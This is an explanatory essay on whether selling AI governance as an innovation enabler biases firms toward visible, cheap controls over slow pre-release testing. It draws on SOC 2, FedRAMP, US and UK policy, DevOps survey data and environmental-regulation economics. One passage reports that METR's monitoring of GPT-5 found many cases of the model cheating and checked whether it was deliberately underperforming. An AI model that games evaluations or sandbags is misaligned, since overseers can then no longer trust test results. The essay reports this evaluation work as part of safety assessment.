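# How selling governance as an aid to innovation shapes which safety controls get built

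## What a safety control is and how one comes to be bought

A company's AI governance is the set of rules, checks and records it uses to decide what its AI systems may do and who answers for them. Software vendors, consultancies and governments often present governance as an aid to innovation. In this enabler framing, they argue that a firm with good governance can deploy faster and sell more. The consultancy Bain & Company calls governance "scaffolding for safe autonomy" and denies that it is a brake. Sure (2026) writes in *AGL-1*, a reference design for corporate AI governance, that the purpose of the governance layer "is not to slow AI delivery". Companies have limited money and time for safety, and an argument about speed may change what they spend them on.

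Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. The agent answers customers' complaints and can issue refunds. The company can add only one more safety measure. One option is to buy a register this week that lists its agents, who owns them and where they run. Microsoft (2026) began selling one on 1 May as part of Agent 365, which costs $15 per user per month, and Microsoft's partners offer to tighten agents' permissions "without slowing delivery". The other option is to spend three weeks on a test in which outsiders try to trick the agent into refunding people who bought nothing, and to hold the release if they succeed.

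Three weeks is realistic, though the figure comes from a bigger kind of test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a spot-checked compilation from public documents. The compilation also quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. A refund agent probably needs less time, but testing is rarely a small job. Bain's rule of thumb is that building an agent is roughly 20% of the work and evaluating it is about 60%.

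Nor is the register a sham. A company can't test an agent that it doesn't know it has.

### Control, gate, guardrail

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system. It can be technical (a spending cap in software), procedural (a second signature) or just a document. The US standards agency NIST collects several definitions in its glossary entry *security control and privacy control*. One is about as broad and includes policies, guidelines and organisational structures. Another is "measure that is modifying risk", which excludes any measure that has no effect on risk. The definition here says "meant" because companies buy many measures before anyone knows whether they have an effect.

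A gate is a check that can delay or stop a release until the system passes it. The three-week test is a gate only if somebody will hold the release on a bad result; otherwise it is just a study. A guardrail is a limit built into the tools or the system that works without delaying a release. For example, the payment software might refuse any refund above $100.

The industry uses these terms more loosely. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and wrote that some browser agents "gate" logins and payments by asking the user first. By the definitions above, such an approval prompt is a guardrail, because it holds up a single action and doesn't affect the release. The register is a record rather than a gate or a guardrail, since it limits nothing until someone acts on its contents.

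### Four traits that come apart

The argument depends on four properties of a control: how visible it is to a buyer, what it costs, how long it delays release, and how much harm it prevents. A control is visible if a buyer or assessor can easily confirm that it is in place, whether or not it works. The register is very visible, since anyone with a login can open it. The test is less visible. A buyer can easily learn that a test took place, but to judge whether it was a good one they would have to read the method and results and know the subject.

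Some controls are effective and take little work. If the refund agent has no credentials for the payroll database, it can't leak payroll records from there, whatever a malicious customer types. An engineer can remove the credentials in minutes without delaying the release. This example is based on how access systems work rather than on a measurement, and it covers only one harm. Staufer and colleagues found documented limits on tools' permissions and actions for eight of the 30 agents they studied.

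The Plan of Action and Milestones was a safety control that was easy to see but of little use. It was a document in which cloud companies selling to the US government listed known weaknesses and dates for fixing them. An official could check at a glance that a plan existed. FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, eliminated the plans in its 2026 rules. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says companies mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. The plans did let agencies see which weaknesses existed, and FedRAMP has kept that part under the name Accepted Weaknesses.

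METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 is the closest thing to a well-documented example of a control that is slow but effective. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review succeeded at detection, but that prevents harm only to the extent that someone changes the model, or how people use it, in response.

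Among AI agents on the market, visible controls are much more common than published tests. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, only five had no documented compliance standard, but 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. HubSpot's Breeze agents have several compliance certifications and went through an outside penetration test (a simulated break-in), but the company doesn't give the test's method or results. The researchers worked from public information and correspondence with developers, so neither they nor a buyer with the same documents could tell a firm that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing from one that doesn't test.

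### The chain of sale

Vendors decide which controls go into business software, and they mostly build them because someone else asks for them. Before signing a contract, a large buyer sends the vendor a security questionnaire, which the buyer's staff usually base on another organization's framework or checklist. The easiest way for the vendor to answer is to provide a report from an outside assessor. An insurer or regulator may then ask for the same evidence or more.

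| Party | What it can observe | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own code, logs and test results | Buyers |
| Buyer | The vendor's answers and certificates, sometimes an assessor's report | Its own customers, or taxpayers |
| Author of the framework | Public comments and known incidents, rarely any one product | Members, licensees or taxpayers |
| Outside assessor | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Usually the vendor |
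| Insurer | The application form and certificates, later the claims | The policyholder |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand, and incidents afterwards | Taxpayers |

A SOC 2 report is a common form of such evidence in the United States. An accounting firm examines a vendor's controls under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, against one or more of five criteria (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). OneTrust's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers twelve months. The AICPA's page on *System and Organization Controls* describes these reports as help with the risks of outsourcing. Accounting firms also earn money from them, and the Journal of Accountancy introduced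 SOC 2 to accountants in 2011 as an opportunity to expand their services.

METR handles confidential information about unreleased models, and its SOC 2 report is an example of what a buyer gets to read. For METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), a Type 1 report, METR described its system, chose the criteria (security alone) and listed the controls. The auditor judged whether the description was fair and the controls suitably designed on a single day, 1 August 2025, and signed the opinion on 16 December. That opinion holds only "if its controls operated effectively", which a Type 1 examination doesn't test, so a buyer doesn't learn from the report whether the controls worked. The auditor also excluded Amazon's hosting service, on which the system largely runs. These limits are normal for this kind of report and not a lapse by METR.

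The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for the US government. The White House budget office set it up in 2011 so that many agencies could reuse one security assessment. Young (2024), then head of that office, wrote in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* that FedRAMP's purpose is to increase agencies' "adoption and secure use of the commercial cloud". An agency must presume that the assessment is adequate for its own use unless it can show a need for more, or a serious deficiency. The approval is not an endorsement, and each agency still decides what risk to accept. FedRAMP has renamed the approval from "authorization" to "Certification" because so many people took it for a blanket acceptance of risk. The programme is also replacing its older route, Rev5, with one called 20x, which relies on more measurable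 and reusable evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was widely available, and applications for new Rev5 certifications end on 11 June 2027.

In a client-pays assessment, a firm chooses and pays the assessor who examines it. SOC 2 works this way, and so does much of FedRAMP, where cloud companies hire their own assessors from a recognised list. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* justifies this by the saving to taxpayers. Congress put the programme into statute in 2022 but didn't require this arrangement. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* interprets the statute as directing FedRAMP to do the assessments itself while allowing it to use outside assessors.

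Buyers also have trouble seeing costs. In February 2026, FedRAMP gave up a plan to publish the prices of cloud services, assessors and advisers. According to FedRAMP (2026), nearly all the agencies that commented liked the plan, and nearly all the companies objected. A week earlier, FedRAMP had dropped a proposal to make cloud companies and assessors report what assessments cost them (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, FedRAMP, 2026).

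Not every assessor works for a fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company in other ways. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

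An insurer is unusual in this chain because it loses money when a control fails. Kvist, the founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune (2025) that UL Labs, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry, and that car insurers built crash-test standards. In 2025 AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to the security writer Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls and requires technical retests every quarter between annual audits. Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, says assessors must review production code and logs, and the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. If that is accurate, a certificate takes more than paperwork. Kvist nonetheless sells AIUC-1 on speed, as one standard that makes adoption "massively simple". It is too early to know whether insurers will shape safety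 testing for agents as they did for cars.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who sell governance as an aid to innovation make two claims about speed. The weak claim is that some controls reduce harm and also speed deployment, and the strong claim is that governance should never slow it.

It is easy to mistake the weak claim for the strong one, that governance should never cause a delay. Microsoft's announcement uses the phrase "without slowing delivery" to describe one kind of partner service. Sure's sentence is about what a governance layer is for, and a layer could still slow a release now and then even if that isn't its purpose. Bain doesn't make the strong claim either. A manager who hears all three in one week could still come away believing it.

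One good example is enough to establish the weak claim, and FedRAMP would be one if its assessments do reduce harm. Young wrote that by 2024 agencies had reused its approvals hundreds of times across more than 300 services. But FedRAMP can also cause delay, so anyone who values it for its speed already accepts that a delay can be worthwhile. A cloud service within its scope needs approval, and the first agency to want that service may wait a long time so that later ones can move quickly.

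The gap between the claims is easier to see with a little arithmetic. Let *H* be the harm that a control can be expected to prevent, in money, *C* its cost, *D* the number of days it adds to the release (negative if it saves days) and *v* the cost of one day's delay. The control is worth having when

*H* > *C* + *vD*.

The weak claim is that at least one control has *H* above zero and *D* below zero. The strong claim rules out every control with *D* above zero, however large its *H*. Supporting the strong claim requires showing that each control it rules out either fails the inequality or has a faster substitute that works as well. More examples of controls that save days would not show this.

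In the refund agent example, with invented numbers, the test costs $50,000 and each of 21 days of delay costs $10,000, for a total of $260,000. If the test has a one-in-twenty chance of catching a flaw that would have cost $10 million, and the company would then fix it, *H* is $500,000 and the test is worth running. If each day of delay cost $25,000 instead, the total would be $575,000 and the company should skip the test. If the register would also bring the company's next agent to market a month sooner, that would be a good reason to buy the register, but it wouldn't change either calculation for the test.

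The strong claim is most plausible for the faster substitute. A $100 cap on refunds might make much of the test unnecessary, since a trickster could then take only $100 at a time. But a cap on each refund does little against someone who asks for ten thousand refunds, so whether a guardrail can replace a gate depends on the harm.

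## The case that good governance speeds deployment

Security specialists called their work an enabler long before anyone sold AI governance. In 2005 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a code of practice for information security, ISO/IEC 17799, whose introduction said that security would "function as an enabler" for online business and online government. In the 2013 edition of its successor, ISO/IEC 27002, they used the phrase "business enabler". They reasoned that security reassures managers and outsiders that a company's assets are reasonably safe. This weak form of the claim was hardly controversial for online shops, since few people would type a card number into a site they expected to leak it.

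The next version of this argument came from DevOps teams, who run the software they write and release small changes often. In the early 2010s Jason Chan, who led cloud security at Netflix, gave a talk titled *From Gates to Guardrails*. He wanted to build safe defaults into the tools engineers already used, so that security staff would approve fewer releases by hand. In 2019 Amazon used the word "guardrails" for a feature of Control Tower, a service that applies a customer's rules across that customer's cloud accounts. Some of these guardrails blocked a forbidden action and others only reported it, so the word's meaning was already broadening. Amazon has since renamed them all "controls".

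With this slogan, Chan goes further than "business enabler" and recommends removing a kind of control. That is still weaker than the strong claim, because a team can drop manual sign-off for ordinary changes and keep a hard stop for the launch of a new payment system.

People who sell AI governance use both ideas. In *AI Governance*, an article for the consultancy Valorem Reply, Fraser (2025) calls good governance "the steering wheel, not the brake pedal". Bain & Company complains that the approvals in most companies' existing governance are "too sequential", and after listing the risks that agents create, it adds, "These aren't reasons to wait." The database company EDB writes in the summary of *From Bottleneck to Multiplier* that "the usual argument for good governance is that it makes you faster", then offers a different argument.

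These texts show what sellers tell buyers but offer no evidence on whether it is true. Fraser writes that early cloud customers who treated compliance as a blocker fell behind, but gives no figures. Read strictly, the texts also make only the weak claim. Fraser promises less exposure to risk "while still allowing for rapid deployment". Bain's line about waiting comes closest to the strong claim, but Bain then recommends building strong controls early, which could itself take time.

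The SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026) makes a more careful version of the case. Its author, Emre Kazim, co-founded Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. He was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted leading labs to agree on shared safety standards and pace their work. Kazim argued that independent verification "can coexist with a market that rewards speed", whereas collective restraint requires the market to work against its own incentives. His argument is about what companies will agree to, and a delay they refuse might still have been worth having.

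### Two governments adopt the language

The description of governance as an enabler of innovation entered US policy in April 2025, when OMB, the White House budget office, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually shortened to M-25-21. It told agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation". According to the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted an official fact sheet that recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

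OMB makes the weak claim but rejects the strong one, because the same memo also sets conditions that can block deployment. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. OMB gave agencies 365 days to document these practices and told them to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply.

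OMB gave the power to waive safety requirements to each agency's chief AI officer, whose job is to champion AI. The officer can exempt a small, short pilot, or waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify each waiver in writing and report it to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary.

When M-25-21 replaced OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the wording changed more than the rules did. OMB stressed in the 2024 memo that agencies "must effectively manage" their use of AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance in the two memos as similar.

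After the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, shows that the deadline stopped some AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired or rolled back four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the standards. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor posted an update.

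Some of the reclassifications may well be correct, since an office assistant is often not the principal basis for any decision. But which uses fall into the stricter category now depends heavily on the definition of "high-impact". In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB lists access to employment among the effects that make a use high-impact, so the advice depends on how much weight officials give to the AI's output.

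The UK government argued in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) that regulation could speed adoption, because people and businesses adopt what they trust and investors prefer clear rules. Companies had told the government that the lack of common rules across sectors was creating uncertainty. But ministers thought "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold innovation back, so they issued five principles (on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) for existing regulators to apply, and did not put them into law at first.

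Britain still has no dedicated AI law. The Labour government elected in 2024 broke with its predecessor by proposing binding measures on AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. But Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no AI bill in the May 2026 programme. The programme instead included a Regulating for Growth Bill, with "sandboxes" in which firms can test products under controlled conditions where existing rules "currently slow innovation". The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider growth, Pinsent Masons reported. In October the government used a clause in a cyber security bill to seek powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that international agreement should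 come before a national AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports no timetable for one.

One British minister came close to the strong claim in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, accepting the point "that regulation and growth are not a trade-off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the government's own case for sandboxes is that some rules reduce growth, which implies that the minister's point does not hold for all regulation.

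The belief that trust helps growth is also compatible with very different controls, including gates that can delay or stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. It lists gaps in British law, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. A contributor to Computer Weekly likewise argues for legislation on the ground that "right-sized regulation is good for innovation and investment".

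### Trust and the price of risk

People who argue that good governance speeds deployment offer several mechanisms, most often trust. A hospital that can't tell whether a diagnostic tool is safe may buy nothing. If the seller can show that the tool is safe, the hospital buys it sooner, and the seller recovers the cost of the evidence. Some AI providers already offer customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, which suggests that buyers' fears are real. But an indemnity just moves the loss to the seller, and it prevents harm only if the seller then takes more care.

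Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the fullest argument of this kind. They propose four ways to make safety profitable. Insurers can charge riskier firms more, auditors can check firms' claims about themselves, large buyers can set minimum standards, and investors can examine a firm's risks before investing. All four need comparable information, so Tomei, Jain and Franklin also want standard disclosures, such as the results of adversarial tests and how much computing power a developer spends on safety work.

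They write the value of an AI investment to a firm as

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *RAV* is the risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) the expected return, *σ*(*X*) the standard deviation of the return, and *λ* the firm's aversion to risk. They then let *λ* depend on how much the firm doesn't know:

*λ* = *λ*₀ · exp(*sI*).

Here *I* is the gap between what the seller and the buyer know, *λ*₀ is the buyer's aversion to risk when there is no gap, and *s* describes how the buyer reacts to ignorance. Ignorance makes the buyer nervous if *s* is positive and overconfident if *s* is negative.

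The enabler argument holds only if *s* is positive. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $6 million, with *λ*₀ = 1 and *I* = 2. For a nervous buyer with *s* = 0.5, *λ* is about 2.7 and the project is worth about −$6.3 million, so the buyer turns it down. Full disclosure lowers *λ* to 1 and raises the value to $4 million, so the project goes ahead. Now suppose an overconfident buyer with *s* = −0.5 is considering a riskier project, with the same expected return but a standard deviation of $12 million. Without disclosure, *λ* is about 0.37 and the project looks worth about $5.6 million, so the buyer goes ahead. With full disclosure, the project is worth −$2 million and the buyer should stop.

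These numbers are invented, but the second case is plausible. Tomei and colleagues themselves write that *λ* is low during AI hype cycles. If so, better information should speed up some deployments and prevent others, and in a boom it may prevent many. That is a reason to want the information, but it doesn't fit well with a promise that governance always speeds companies up.

The formula also covers only the firm's own gains and losses, so harm to others counts only if the firm pays for it through fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost customers. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone can't protect society adequately, and they worry about "safety washing", in which firms comply only on the surface. They also warn about costs to small firms, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could cut a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

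The evidence is a set of case studies, one for each mechanism. The insurance case is probably the best. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in high-risk areas, some owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. This reduced the damage a storm could do, although the owners would have borne much of that loss anyway.

The example used to support audits is Zoom, the video-calling company, which hired outside security firms in 2020 after criticism of its encryption and privacy, and then improved its security. But Zoom also stopped developing new features for 90 days that spring so its engineers could work on security and privacy. The pause delayed many features while the company was growing extremely fast, yet it seems to have been good business. Zoom is decent evidence that safety and profit can go together, and also that safety work should sometimes delay other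 work.

The case study for investor scrutiny is BP, which lost 55% of its market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Investors then pressed the company hard on risk, and Tomei and colleagues credit that pressure with a shift of $5 billion a year towards renewable energy. But BP cut its planned spending on such businesses by more than that in February 2025, and in any case the scrutiny that mattered came after the spill. None of the case studies compares similar firms with and without the mechanism it illustrates, and none measures how fast anyone deployed.

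### Early checks

Early checks can also speed deployment by reducing rework. A day spent on a check during design could save a month after launch, when engineers may have to withdraw the product, fix the flaw and repeat the tests.

It is plausible that flaws cost more to fix the later they are found, but the evidence is weaker than the software industry's confidence in the idea. The industry has repeated it for decades, often with a figure such as a hundredfold increase in the cost of a fix. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols, Shull and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 software projects and found no general tendency for issues to take longer to fix when engineers found them in a later phase. Those projects used an unusually disciplined development process, so less orderly teams might still see the effect. The study also measured engineers' time, not the effect of a late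 flaw on customers. Even so, a vendor who says that early governance pays for itself through less rework needs evidence for that claim.

Google has much better evidence for one early check. Many of the worst security holes in software are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. The older languages C and C++ allow these mistakes, but Rust's compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects most of them. In a November post titled *Rust in Android: move fast and fix things*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported what happened when Google wrote more of its Android operating system in Rust.

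Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code historically. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The Rust code was also quicker to ship. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

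To make the comparison fair, Google used changes of similar size from Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But teams chose what to write in Rust, so this wasn't an experiment, and old C++ code may be harder to work on for reasons unrelated to the language. These factors could explain some or all of the difference in review time, but they are very unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference in vulnerabilities, especially since engineers understand well how the compiler prevents them.

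This is a strong example for the weak claim because harm and speed were both measured on the same product. The compiler holds up work, but usually for seconds or minutes, while the engineer still has the code open. The example has two limits. Google had to train engineers and build tools before it saw any of these gains, so a company that counts only the faster reviews will understate the cost. Rust also prevents only a narrow class of error that a machine can recognise exactly, so a refund agent written entirely in Rust can still act on a customer's false claim.

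### Clear limits and slow reviews

Companies also lose time when nobody knows what the rules are. If a team must argue each case with the legal department, it may wait weeks for an answer that a one-page policy could have given. Fraser writes that teams "innovate faster when they know where the boundaries sit". The companies that complained to the British government about uncertainty made much the same point about law.

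Reviews can also be so slow that people avoid them. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance staff, warns that frameworks that slow developers down too much "will likely be bypassed". Fraser cites a Deloitte figure that 40% of employees report using AI tools without formal approval. The figure doesn't show that slow approval is the reason, since some employees may not know they need approval and others may expect a refusal.

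If teams skip a release gate at random, its benefit and most of its burden shrink together, because a team that skips a three-week test also avoids the three-week delay. A test worth running on every agent would therefore still be worth running on half of them. Skipping is a stronger argument against the gate if the teams with the riskiest products are the ones that skip, or if teams that skip also hide what they have built, so that nobody can monitor it. A company can respond by making the review faster or harder to skip, for example by having the release software block any system without a recorded test result.

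The best-known data on slow reviews come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Smith, Humble and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about a thousand software professionals and sorted them into four performance groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from a failure, and what share of changes failed. In the lowest group, 46–60% of changes failed, compared with at most 15% in the others.

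Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. The researchers found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. The researchers recommended that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch bad changes early.

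This is useful, but a survey taken at one time can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. A company may set up a board because it has just had a run of outages. Old systems, strict regulators and cautious managers could lead to both boards and slow releases. The same person also reports on both the process and the results, and someone who dislikes the process may rate the results lower.

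The finding about failure rates is open to the same doubt. In a hypothetical example, every disorganised firm has a board, which cuts the failure rate of its changes from 40% to 20%, while well-run firms have no boards and a failure rate of 15%. A survey would find a higher failure rate at firms with boards, even though the boards had halved the rate at those firms.

The survey gives anyone who wants to keep an approval board a reason to measure what it catches. If boards made routine changes much safer, and the firms that used them were otherwise typical, the benefit should have appeared in the data. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim went further and concluded from similar data that approval by an outside body was worse than no approval process at all, but the data don't establish that causal claim.

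DORA's surveys count a change as failed if it degrades a service and needs a fix. Such failures are frequent and soon noticed. An agent that leaks medical records once in two years would barely affect the failure rate, yet this is the kind of event that a slow test before release is supposed to prevent. DORA's results are a decent argument for dropping review by a change-board manager who reads a one-page summary of each release, but they hardly bear on whether to drop testing by outsiders who spend three weeks attacking a product.

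### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have debated a similar argument about environmental law since 1991, when the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that strict but well-designed environmental rules can make companies more competitive. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that pollution is often waste and that managers overlook savings until a rule forces them to look. One of their examples was the electronics firm Raytheon, which had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It found a reusable substitute and ended up with better products and lower operating costs.

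Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that such savings exist but are small beside the cost of compliance. They also doubted that profitable companies routinely miss easy savings that a regulator can make them find. Porter answered that objection by arguing that managers have limited time and information. This seems right, but it explains only why a rule sometimes uncovers a saving and gives no reason to expect one from any particular rule.

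Later tests mostly support the claim about innovation but not the claim about profit. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that research spending in US manufacturing industries rose somewhat after compliance spending rose, but they found no clear effect on patents. Using a survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven industrialised countries, Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti, Johnstone and colleagues (2011) found that stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, which was in turn associated with better business performance, but the gain was smaller than the direct cost of the policy. In the 103 studies that Cohen and Tubb (2018) pooled, the most common result was no significant effect on competitiveness, and positive results were more likely for countries or regions than for single firms.

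Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) used factory-level data to study the US Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on counties with dirtier air. They compared polluting plants in those counties with similar plants elsewhere and estimated that the stricter rules reduced polluting plants' productivity by about 4.8%. This design is better than a survey of opinions, and the result is evidence against the idea that regulation generally pays for itself at the firms that have to comply.

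Environmental rules are an imperfect guide to AI controls, because cutting a steel mill's emissions doesn't usually make customers trust its steel. AI governance may recover more of its cost through sales. But the Clean Air Act shows why a control can be worth having even when a company recovers none of its cost. In a 1997 report to Congress, the EPA estimated that the law's benefits from 1970 to 1990, mainly longer and healthier lives, were worth about 40 times what it cost. Factories lost productivity, but the benefits to the country exceeded the costs even if the EPA overstated that ratio tenfold.

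### How much of this reaches the strong claim

Rust in Android is enough to show that the weak claim is true, since Google reduced a serious harm and shipped its changes faster. The other evidence adds less. DORA's survey suggests that companies can remove some slow approvals without causing more failures, which would save time but wouldn't reduce harm. Tomei and colleagues give good reasons to expect that insurers and large buyers can make some safety work profitable, but don't measure how often this happens. The work on the Porter hypothesis suggests that rules prompt some useful invention, but that the firm that pays for it often doesn't get its money back.

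Nothing here supports the strong claim. DORA's findings and Google's use of Rust come closest, because together they suggest how to replace slow checks with fast ones, and someone could hope to do that at every gate. This may be mostly achievable for routine software changes. But Google could rely on a fast check for memory bugs because engineers can define exactly what a memory bug is. People who test an AI agent before release are often looking for failures that nobody has described yet, and a company can't yet write rules for those failures that would make the test unnecessary.

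## The case that the framing favours visible and cheap controls

A manager who has promised that governance will speed up launches can easily defend a register that the company installs this week. A three-week test by outsiders is much harder to defend. The case against the enabler framing is that this happens across the whole market, so companies end up with controls that are easy to show and quick to install, whatever they do about harm. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

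1. Buyers reward controls they can see.
2. Sellers drop controls that delay a sale.
3. A control's visibility and speed are poor guides to how much harm it prevents.
4. Therefore the controls that companies build differ from those that would prevent the most harm.

Companies could build the wrong set of controls without anyone lying, even if every control on the market did roughly what its seller promised. But the argument needs all three premises. For example, if quick controls were usually also the most protective, as Rust's compiler is for memory bugs, choosing for speed would do little damage.

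### What buyers can see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer the price of an average car, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the cars left on the market get worse. A careful AI vendor has a similar problem. If buyers can't tell its well-tested agent from a rival's untested one, it can't charge more for the testing, and the rival can undercut it.

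The owner of a bad car finds out fairly soon, but buyers can't judge the quality of some things even after using them, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these "credence goods" in 1973. Protection against rare harms is close to a credence good. Suppose a weak agent leaks records in one year out of ten and a strong agent in one year out of a hundred. The weak agent has a 90% chance of a first year without a leak and the strong one has a 99% chance, so the buyer learns almost nothing from such a year about which agent they have.

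Buyers who can't judge safety will base their decisions on something else. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build on a 2010 paper about corporate social responsibility by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, which they read as showing that when an audience responds only to an action it can see, that action can crowd out effort the audience can't see.

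The best objection is that markets have ways of dealing with this. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences. A bank that plans to put an agent in front of a million customers can also hire people to attack it first. If the vendor sells the same product to everyone, small buyers then benefit from the bank's scrutiny without paying for it. This seems a good answer for cloud storage, where a few suppliers sell much the same service to everybody. It is weaker for agents, because each customer connects an agent to different systems with different permissions, so the bank's tests don't cover the setup at a dentist's office.

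Many buyers don't try to look at real quality, though economists generally assume they would if they could. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a reason in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from the work its people do every day. Organisations often adopt such structure because everyone expects a responsible organisation to have it. Their examples include safety rules and No Smoking signs, which protect a company from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement".

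Symbolic adoption means taking up a practice for the approval it brings without building it into daily work, whereas substantive adoption changes what people do. Meyer and Rowan argued that close inspection would expose the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its work, so organisations keep the two apart and try to avoid inspection. They called this "decoupling". They thought outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies usually cooperate, because accepting credentials is easier than checking the work itself. If that is right, giving buyers more information won't help much, because many of them aren't looking for it.

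Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it. They also limited its scope, writing that efficiency often decides which organisations succeed when people can easily evaluate their output. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught badly. By that standard, the theory should apply weakly to a spam filter, whose failures people notice within the hour, and strongly to a test for a leak that may never happen. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. People who have publicly committed to a policy may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed.

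### How audits and laws adjust to what firms can show

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1997) doubted that outside checks always narrow the gap between appearance and practice. He was writing about the spread of audits since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Auditors can't watch every operation, so they came to examine the organisation's own system for controlling its operations. This gave the organisation a reason to make that system easy to check. The Type 1 report on METR's security is an example.

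An audit of the system is often the only practical check, and it can be a good one. Nobody can reread a million refund decisions, but an auditor can confirm that the software rejects any refund above $100. The value of such an audit depends on how reliably the system prevents the harm, so confirming a hard limit in software is worth much more than confirming that a policy document tells staff to consider the risks of refunds.

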